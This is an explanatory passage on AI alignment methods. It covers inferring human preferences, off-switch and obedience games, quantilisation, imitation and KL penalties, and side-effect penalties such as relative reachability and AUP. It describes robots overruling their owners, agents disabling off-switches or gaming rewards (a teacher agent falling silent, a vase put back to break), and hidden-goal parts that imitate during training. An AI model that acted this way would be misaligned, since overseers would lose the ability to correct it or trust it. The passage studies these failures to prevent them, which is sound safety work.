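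Uneven attention can make votes violate the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C to equal those of A over C. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Random voting noise would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred. A single score per model therefore can't fully explain the votes, although the misfit was small. This is only weak evidence about attention, because differences between voters or between the questions they asked could also have caused the misfit.

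The check also misses some biases entirely. If raters' preference for length adds a constant 0.405 to the log-odds for every 100 extra words, the log-odds still add up, and the reward model learns the length bonus without any sign of a problem.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take, because this gives information that their choices don't. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Nobody has yet shown that response times reveal hidden differences between chatbot answers. A rater who doesn't notice an invented quotation may decide quickly, as if the choice were easy. Wen and colleagues found that raters were more often confident that wrong outputs were right after the model had been trained with RLHF.

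## Deciding how hard to optimise an inferred utility

After a learner has inferred a utility function from someone's trips or ratings, it still has to decide how far to trust it. It could copy the person, maximise the inferred utility, or do something in between.

Suppose the learner thinks the commuter is equally likely to like the bridge or to want only the faster road and be wrong about which road that is. If it takes the bridge on a share p of mornings, it gains 1.386p in the first case and 1.386(1 − p) in the second. The average is 0.693 whatever p is. Copying her, always taking the bridge and tossing a coin are therefore equally good on average, and the learner can do better only by finding out more.

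### What an answer is worth

A learner that knew the truth would earn 1.386 every morning, so a reliable answer is worth 0.693 a morning for as long as her situation lasts. The learner gains less by asking when it is more confident. At 90% confidence it earns 1.247 without an answer, so asking can add only 0.139. If her answers are right only 80% of the time, an answer is worth 0.416 when the two cases are equally likely, but nothing at 90% confidence, because it would never change the learner's decision.

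An answer cannot lower the expected payoff if the learner has sound probabilities and uses the answer well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives this from the fact that the best achievable value is a convex function of belief. For the commuter, the graph of this value against the learner's belief is a V with its lowest point at 50%. An answer moves the belief up or down, and the average height of the two new points is never below the starting height. The calculation leaves out the time and attention it takes her to answer questions.

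The wording of the question also matters. If the learner asks which road she prefers, she will probably name the bridge whether she likes it or cares only about time, because she thinks it is faster. A better question is which road she would take if both took 20 minutes. She will choose the bridge if she likes it and have no preference if she cares only about time.

### Why an uncertain agent defers

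In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, because the person's actions are evidence about the reward they share.

Suppose the commuter's car plans to switch her from the bridge to the ring road. If keeping to the bridge counts as zero, the switch would either gain her 1.386 or lose her 1.386. The table compares switching her without asking and letting her veto the change.

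| Car's confidence that the ring road is better | Go ahead | Let her veto, if she always judges correctly | Let her veto, if she judges correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.416 |
| 90% | 1.109 | 1.247 | 0.970 |

The car should let her decide except when it is 90% confident and she is only 80% reliable, because it then expects to do better by overruling her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar trade-off in earlier work on the "off-switch game", where a robot's obedience depends on its uncertainty and on the person's rationality. The table also assumes that her errors are random. That assumption fails if she wrongly believes that the ring road is slow, because she will veto it precisely when it would help her.

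Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. They proved that the best policy is to infer the person's reward function from her orders and optimise its average under the robot's beliefs. If the robot's model is right, this policy never earns less reward on average than blind obedience, and it earns more if she sometimes errs. Always obeying is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the less rational the person was, the more the robot gained in the long run from overruling her, but the longer it took to learn what she wanted.

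These results depend on the robot having the right model. Suppose it records only travel times, and the bridge takes 20 minutes, the ring road 15 and a third road 25. The ring road is best if the commuter likes short trips, and the third road is best if she likes long ones. The bridge isn't best under either preference, so the robot will overrule her every time she tells it to take the bridge. Its uncertainty doesn't protect her, because it covers only how much she cares about time and whether she prefers shorter or longer trips.

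In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and could still eventually reach the best performance. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

They also designed a robot that obeys its first ten orders while it checks its model. The robot infers a reward function from each order alone and tests whether that function would lead to the same order. If it often would not, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. But it would not detect the commuter's false belief about the ring road, because a liking for the bridge fully explains her orders.

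### Choosing the question

A robot can choose the questions whose answers should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adapts this approach to people who teach some parts of a task carefully and neglect others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person nearby. A standard learner treats the neglected distance as evidence of what the teacher wants, then uses its early questions to undo that conclusion.

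The method uses an earlier technique to detect which features the teacher neglected in the demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about what the teacher left unclear. Before each question, the robot can also tell the teacher which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

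In simulations, the robot's choices after five questions were 13.0% better on average than those of the standard method, and the largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. In a study of 12 people, both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the inferred reward. The researchers told participants what to value so that they could measure accuracy. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when that list is wrong. In the simulations, listing a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot discard good information.

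In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose quickly and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant said she was unsure how much priority to give it.

A learner can reduce its uncertainty without improving its decision. Finding out which radio station the commuter likes might reduce its uncertainty as much as finding out why she takes the bridge, but only the second answer affects the route. If a question would take a lot of time or money to answer, the learner should first estimate how much the answer would improve the outcome.

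### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

When nobody is available to answer, the learner can limit how far it departs from what people do. One method is to choose the policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π from the human policy)

where KL is the divergence used earlier to compare mistake models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(r(a) / λ)

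The penalty in RLHF has the same form, with the original language model in place of the human policy.

Suppose the learner has inferred that the bridge is worth 1.386 and the ring road 0. People choose the bridge at odds of four to one. With λ = 1, the reward multiplies those odds by exp(1.386), or about 4, making them 16 to one, so the bridge's share rises from 80% to 94.1%.

| Penalty λ | Share of mornings on the bridge | Payoff if she likes the bridge | Payoff if she is misinformed about times |
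|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copy her) | 80% | 1.109 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 1.232 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 94.1% | 1.304 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 1.365 | 0.021 |
| Near 0 (optimise fully) | 100% | 1.386 | 0 |

If the two cases are equally likely, every row still averages 0.693. A strong penalty makes sense when a mistake could lose much more than a success could gain.

For example, suppose the commuter drives along the tram tracks on one morning in a million, and an error in the inferred reward function gives this a value of 10. With λ = 1, the learner does it on 0.6% of mornings. If the error makes the value 20, the learner does it on 99.3% of mornings. A fixed penalty therefore protects her only if the errors in the inferred reward are not too large. An action she would never take keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

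### Sampling from the best human-like actions

*Quantilisation* sets a limit that does not depend on the size of the error. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for goals that leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions a person might take by their inferred utility, then samples from the best 1/Q of them in proportion to how likely the person is to take each one. At Q = 1 it copies the person, and as Q grows it approaches the best action she might take.

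The bound on risk follows directly. The chosen actions made up a share 1/Q of human behaviour and now make up all of the quantiliser's behaviour, so their probabilities are Q times as large. Every other action has its probability reduced, usually to zero. Therefore, for any action a,

P(a) ≤ Q × π_human(a)

The total risk, summed over all harmful actions, therefore rises at most Q-fold. At Q = 5, the chance of driving along the tram tracks is at most five in a million, even if the inferred reward is enormous. The same bound applies to average harm, so if human behaviour causes hidden harm of k on average, the quantiliser causes at most Qk.

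Quantilisation protects against rare disasters but not common mistakes. The commuter takes the bridge on 80% of mornings, so if the learner believes the bridge is better, the best fifth of her behaviour is all bridge trips. A quantiliser with Q = 5 would take the bridge every day and earn nothing if she is misinformed about the times. The bound allows this because five times 80% is more than 100%.

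Repeated use can also destroy the bound. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of carrying out some disastrous sequence of steps, and the learner quantilises each step separately at Q = 5:

| Steps quantilised separately | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three | No bound, since 125% exceeds certainty |

Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of moves by five. Suppose three moves are harmless alone but disastrous together, and a person has a 20% chance of making each one. She makes all three 0.8% of the time. If each move ranks highest at its step, the quantiliser makes all three with certainty.

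If each day's harm depends only on what happens that day, total expected harm still rises at most Q-fold, because the daily bounds add up instead of multiplying. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilisation to sequences of decisions. Another solution is to quantilise once over complete plans. This restores the Q-fold bound but limits the benefit, because the learner must choose from the best fifth of whole human-like plans and cannot improve every step separately.

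*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilisation gives the best guarantee. Quantilisation is best when the stated reward can overestimate an action's true value by any amount but underestimate it only up to a limit, as Taylor had proved for a similar case. If the overestimate is limited but the underestimate is not, either full optimisation or imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

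Carey then tested quantilisers in three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a robot meant to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and a fully optimising agent leaned until it fell. Quantilisers achieved better true performance than the optimiser in all three games. Sampling from the best 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilisers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the procedure in the theorems.

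A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler approximation, which is to draw N actions from a model of human behaviour and take the one with the highest inferred utility. The chance that N draws include a given action is at most N times its chance in one draw, so a similar bound holds. However, this bound is relative to the model, not to the people it imitates. A commenter in Forethought's newsletter still considers how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

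### When the reference is a learned copy

Both methods require knowledge of how people behave, but in practice a learner has only an imitation trained on examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to a good imitation does not guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose the commuter never drives on the tram tracks, but an imitation of her does on one morning in 200. The imitation fits her closely, with a divergence of only 0.005. A policy identical to the imitation incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the commuter is infinite because it does something she never would.

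The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analysed an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the person, a slightly longer one describes someone who behaves like her until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so their relative weight stays the same.

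If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise the reward, incurring a total penalty of at most about 20 bits over the rest of its life. More training data helps only by making the simplest new events more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

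They tested part of the argument using the language model Mixtral as the imitation. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over each conversation to 10 or 20 nats. A limit of 10 nats still allows the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations.

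With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a middling score of 0.5 each time. The agent used many of its nats at the start to establish this pattern and then needed few to continue it. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

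Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent like this. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than the budget suggests, but this is a guess about training data they didn't measure. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern that the imitation allows. These systems were too weak to test the more dangerous behaviour in the theorem.

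Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose two models of the commuter are plausible:

| | Bridge | Ring road | Tram tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Second model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 20% | 0% |

The remaining 10% is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If one of the plausible models is right, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. An earlier proof implies that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying near human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

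### The dispute over whether imitation is safe

An agent that only imitates doesn't search for patterns that earn a high reward, so it is less likely to find the ones that Cohen's agents exploited. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever taken control of all humanity, and few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A system that did both would imitate humans very poorly, and its training would have pushed it away from such behaviour.

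Several critics worry about what might develop inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argued that accurate prediction may require part of the system to decide what to compute, and that this part might seek control of the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would never have observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so the simplest belief consistent with its experience would be that they have no such effect.

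Cohen and Hutter consider another scenario, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a network contains a part with its own goal. During training, this part lets the network imitate people so that training leaves the part unchanged. Afterwards, it pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would contribute nothing to the imitation except approving it, so training should gradually replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

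David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal in the best possible way" instead of "achieve it as a human would", because the first is often a simpler description. Cohen and Hutter respond that the imitator has to fit all its training data, most of which shows people acting in ordinary, imperfect ways.

Cohen and Hutter paraphrased their opponents' arguments, and some of those opponents had claimed only that the scenarios were possible. The replies are plausible, but most depend on judgements about which beliefs or programs are simpler, and Cohen and Hutter offer no experiments to test them.

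Their conclusion also concerns only extinction. An accurate imitation could repeat human carelessness and cruelty on a much larger scale. If a person makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions, a perfect copy that makes a million decisions a day will make one such choice a day on average. A quantiliser with Q = 5 that made as many decisions could average five such choices a day.

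## Keeping the agent close to the existing state of the world

Imitation and quantilisation keep a system close to what people do. Some researchers instead limit how much a system changes the world. Under such a limit, a household robot could carry a tray in a way no person would, as long as it left the vases, the furniture and the people in the house much as they were.

### Why a doubtful mistake model is a reason to change little

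Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a learner should be cautious because its mistake model may be wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A learner that trusts her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that trusts her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. At least one of the learners has a wrong mistake model, and they think a perfect one is very hard to build. They would rather have the system go back to being unsure and stay able to pursue either goal until it knows more.

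In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, said he felt extremely pessimistic about a system that "learns human preferences and then acts in large scale ways in the world". He thought learning someone's preferences might work for recommending films or running a reception desk. For larger questions, he preferred to keep AI systems out, or to have them predict what people would say and use the answers directly. Rohin Shah, the other guest, mostly agreed. His own doubts were about settling questions such as population ethics before anyone builds human-level AI. Neither proposed a penalty on change, so their remarks support limiting what a learner takes on more than they support any particular method.

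There are three separate reasons for staying near the existing state of the world, and they don't always recommend the same limits.

Evidence about preferences comes from ordinary situations. Dragan pointed out in her 2024 talk that a system may meet something that never came up in training and have no reason to avoid it. It may also learn that a little of something, such as persuasion, is good without ever learning that a lot of it is bad. Suppose a scenic detour of m minutes is worth m − 0.05m² to the commuter. A learner sees her take detours of one, two and three minutes and assumes that every minute is worth the same. An estimate of 0.85 a minute fits all three detours to within 0.1. For a detour of 30 minutes, the learner predicts a value of 25.5, but the true value is −15.

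Another reason is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe chores as ways we want our houses to be different, but add that most "different" states of a house are not very desirable. A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants is therefore more likely to make a room worse than better by changing things.

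Large changes can also be hard to undo. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats the design of a reward function as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the function after seeing the results. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the reward function and lose little. If it breaks expensive equipment, they can still fix the reward function, but the robot can no longer do the task that the corrected function rewards.

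A robot that only has to avoid irreversible changes may rearrange all the furniture, since it can put everything back. It should leave the furniture alone if it also has to respect the owner's preferences, because she arranged the room to suit herself.

### Penalising states that become harder to reach

Most methods subtract a penalty for change from the task reward:

total reward = r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′)

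Here s is the state the agent has produced, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far apart they are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the rationality parameter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to explain why they prefer a penalty to an outright ban. A robot should go around a vase rather than break it to save a few seconds. But a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, even though it can't put them back together. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved but not the value of the omelette.

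An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, the probability that an agent trying to get from x to y would ever arrive. A discounted version treats y as less reachable if getting there takes longer. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

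Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over all the states the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. It has four possible states, depending on which vases are intact:

| State of the room | States still reachable | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
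|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase broken | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before, so the eleventh would add about 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and they suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would again depend on a mistake model.

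In a small gridworld used to test the idea, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it somewhere the agent can retrieve it from. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is putting the box in the corner, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did one with the unreachability penalty. Unreachability penalised both paths equally because even the push on the longer path can't be undone exactly, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

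The researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance. A designer who had overlooked a side effect wouldn't know to include it in the score, so choosing β would be harder in practice.

### What to compare the present with

Nothing in the box test moves unless the agent moves it. Where other things are happening too, the result depends on the baseline s′.

| Baseline | Comparison state | What can go wrong |
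|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent first found it | The agent prevents changes that other people or natural processes would cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays nothing for harm that doing nothing would also have caused, and a simple version misses delayed harm |

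Krakovna and colleagues used a sushi restaurant to show the fault in the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If the customer eats the sushi, the starting state becomes unreachable, so the agent has a reason to stop him. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability took the dish away and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The inaction and stepwise baselines both brought the score close to 1, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

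A second conveyor-belt test showed the fault in the inaction baseline. A vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so in both conveyor-belt tests the penalty caused a failure that was rare or absent without it.

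Stepwise inaction avoids both faults. Each comparison covers only the latest action, so the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by destroying it afterwards. But an agent that puts a vase *on* the belt is never penalized, because the vase is still intact right after that action, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not save it. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by simulating the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in both. This requires a model that predicts how the world changes when the agent does nothing.

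The correction doesn't help if doing nothing is disastrous. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing, so a self-driving car would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway. Comparing with a car that simply follows the road would solve this, but Krakovna and colleagues find such a default hard to define for every task. A designer could also compare with what people expect the agent to do, but the agent would then have to learn their expectations.

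### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), Turner and colleagues' method, replaces reachable states with a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most an agent could earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is the total change across these goals:

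penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

AUP divides this by the total attainable after doing nothing, so that it doesn't matter in what units the goals are measured, and subtracts the result from the task reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose a robot has to reach a door and a vase stands in the way. With λ = 0.67 and three auxiliary goals, the calculation might be:

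| | Do nothing | Knock the vase over | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable for "show a guest the vase" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Attainable for "water the plant by the window" | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Attainable for "stand by the door" | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total change | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Amount subtracted from the reward | 0 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The robot goes round the vase if the longer route costs it less than about 0.22 of task reward.

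This method doesn't require anyone to know whether the owner likes the vase. Turner and colleagues reason that very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if that one isn't in the set. This protection doesn't depend on any assumption about how people err. The uncertain robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* overruled its owner because its model lacked a feature she cared about, whereas an AUP agent could still protect a feature that its task reward left out.

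The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, so that it discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent more able to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not deter this, and once the switch was disabled, the designers could no longer correct the agent.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. They compared it with an ordinary learner, with relative reachability in its original form (which uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses), and with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

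| What the agent should avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary learner |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing up and down | Ordinary learner |
| Disabling its off-switch | Ordinary learner, relative reachability, AUP with the starting-state baseline, AUP that counts only losses, AUP without a planning model |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability, AUP with the inaction baseline |
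| Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

Only the full method, which used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted both gains and losses, passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them too if it used the same baseline and counted gains, so the results are better evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals.

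The version without a planning model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. It could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next, so disabling the switch now seemed to change very little. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with actual shutdown gives 250. The agents that passed had perfect models of their small worlds and could plan nine steps ahead, which no agent in a real house could match.

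The standard set-up used 30 random auxiliary functions, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that most goals depend on the same things. If they didn't, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that discouraged the side effect. This is good evidence about grids with a handful of objects, but in a larger world, random goals might mostly concern things nobody cares about. The researchers suggest using goals related to the task instead, such as those of an agent previously trained to handle vases.

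The choice of λ also mattered. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal to finish the task, because reaching it ended the test and left the agent unable to pursue anything else. When λ was small, side effects returned. The researchers suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than raising the penalty after accidents, but it works only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour does.

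### Inferring wishes from how people have left things

A penalty on change discourages an agent from removing a dead leaf from the carpet almost as much as from breaking a vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead try to infer which features of the present state people care about. Their method needs no demonstrations, because the learner infers from a single observed state what people must have wanted for the world to end up that way.

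Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in a busy hallway. If the owner cares about the vase, the probability that it would still be intact is 0.95, and if she doesn't, it is 0.30. From even odds, the probability that she cares becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76

The numbers 0.95 and 0.30 come from a mistake model. They depend on how careful the owner is and how often she has the chance to break the vase. The table shows what the robot would conclude under other assumptions, and what it would conclude from a broken vase.

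| What the robot assumes about the owner | Chance the vase is intact if she cares | Chance if she doesn't | Belief that she cares, vase intact | Belief that she cares, vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with things she values | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Clumsy even with things she values | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Never walks past the vase | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robot draws nearly the same conclusion about the intact vase whether it assumes the owner is careful or clumsy. Its conclusion about the broken one depends much more on that assumption, because it has to decide whether she made a mistake. So this method is more reliable for protecting what people have kept than for working out what they regret losing.

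In general, the probability of the observed state s₀ under a reward function with weights θ is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past behaviour | θ)

where the sum runs over every course of behaviour that could have ended in s₀. Shah and colleagues assume that the person, whom they call Alice, is Boltzmann-rational. They find the weights that best explain s₀ and add the resulting reward function to the one the designer specified.

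In gridworlds, they compared this with a penalty for any difference from the starting state's features and with the relative reachability penalty.

| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Pick apples, with no stated task | Failed | Failed | Passed |
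| Keep the train running with a new battery, as the stated reward asks | Passed only if weak | Passed only if weak | Passed |
| Keep it running when the stated reward leaves this out | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In the second test, the agent penalized for changed features broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The inferring agent ignored the train's position, which did not help explain the state the agent found.

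The battery tests involve a side effect that Alice wants. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. The inferring agent saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concluded that she disliked having batteries around, because the evidence hardly distinguishes these two wishes. That did no harm here, but a robot that acted on the second wish elsewhere might throw batteries away.

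It failed the last test for the reason shown in the bottom row of the vase table. The robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase, so the intact vase gave the robot no evidence about her preferences. When the robot was unsure where she had started, it also considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it left the vase alone.

The learner also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the hallway figures apply to one month, then after two months an intact vase has a probability of 0.90 if she cares and 0.09 if she doesn't, and the belief that she cares rises to 0.91. In Shah and colleagues' tests, when the robot assumed too short a time, it remained unsure what she wanted. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but was misled about what to do. For example, if it assumed that Alice had acted for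 100 steps and she had collected only two apples, it inferred that she didn't care much for apples. At worst, the wrong assumption in these tests reduced performance to the level of the specified reward alone.

The experiments gave the robot a list of relevant features and a perfect model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed these requirements by training networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. On simulated robots, the method recovered fairly good performance from a few states produced by a policy optimised for the task. The paper concluded that information from observed states could reduce the need for human supervision but not completely replace it.

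### Pausing before an option disappears

AUP's penalty enters the reward function, so it discourages any plan that would have a large effect, including a plan the agent could safely begin and reconsider later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted an agent to start on such plans and stop only when the next action would close off something valuable. They define the impact of an action as

impact(s, a) = average over R of max(Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, a), 0)

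where the average runs over the reward functions the learner still considers possible, weighted by their probability. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × impact(s, a), where Q(s, a) measures task reward alone.

Suppose a learner that is 90% confident the commuter likes the bridge plans to move her to a house beside it, from which she couldn't use the ring road. If she cares only about time, and the ring road is still the faster way to work, she would lose 1.386 on each of the next 1,000 mornings, or 1,386 in total. The learner gives this a 10% chance, so the expected loss from removing the option is 138.6. Searching for houses and arranging viewings leave the ring road available, so the learner can do both and pause before she signs the contract, when it is worth interrupting her to ask why she takes the bridge.

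An agent that planned perfectly under uncertainty wouldn't need this extra term, because it would already account for the value of what it might learn later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the term because the known methods for planning this way at the time took too much computation and worked only where no action could permanently remove an option.

Their version has two weaknesses that AUP with random goals avoids. First, it protects only the goals that the learner thinks possible, so a mistake model that wrongly rules out the commuter's real wishes also leaves them unprotected. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a learner that trusts its sources more is less robust when they are wrong. Second, the formula counts only losses, and in Turner and colleagues' tests the agents that did this disabled their off-switches.

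### Harms in the present and changes people want

The strongest objection to all these methods is that the present contains diseases, poverty and polluted rivers as well as vases that people have chosen to keep. Inference from the state can misread such things because it assumes that Alice could have changed what she disliked. A learner that made the same assumption about a disease nobody can cure would conclude that people didn't mind it. A learner makes the same kind of error about Freedman and colleagues' shopper, who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. Shah and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which people want something they didn't produce, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. A learner that looks only for the results of human effort would not infer that they want it.

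Penalizing change doesn't require assuming that the present is good. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives no penalty for leaving a disease alone and may receive one for curing it, but a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette. Someone therefore has to specify that the cure is wanted, or the learner has to infer it. If the specification or inference is right, the penalty only makes the agent choose a less disruptive way to cure the disease.

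Useful work often changes the world as much as harmful work does. Building a hospital on a field makes the empty field unreachable, and so does dumping waste there. A penalty weak enough to allow the hospital may also allow the dump if an error in the inferred reward makes the dump look equally valuable. Relative reachability is at most 1, so the penalty at any one step is at most β. With β = 3, the penalty would be too small to offset an error that adds 10 to the reward for a single harmful action. The penalty for departing from human behaviour has the same weakness, but quantilisation limits the risk however large the error is.

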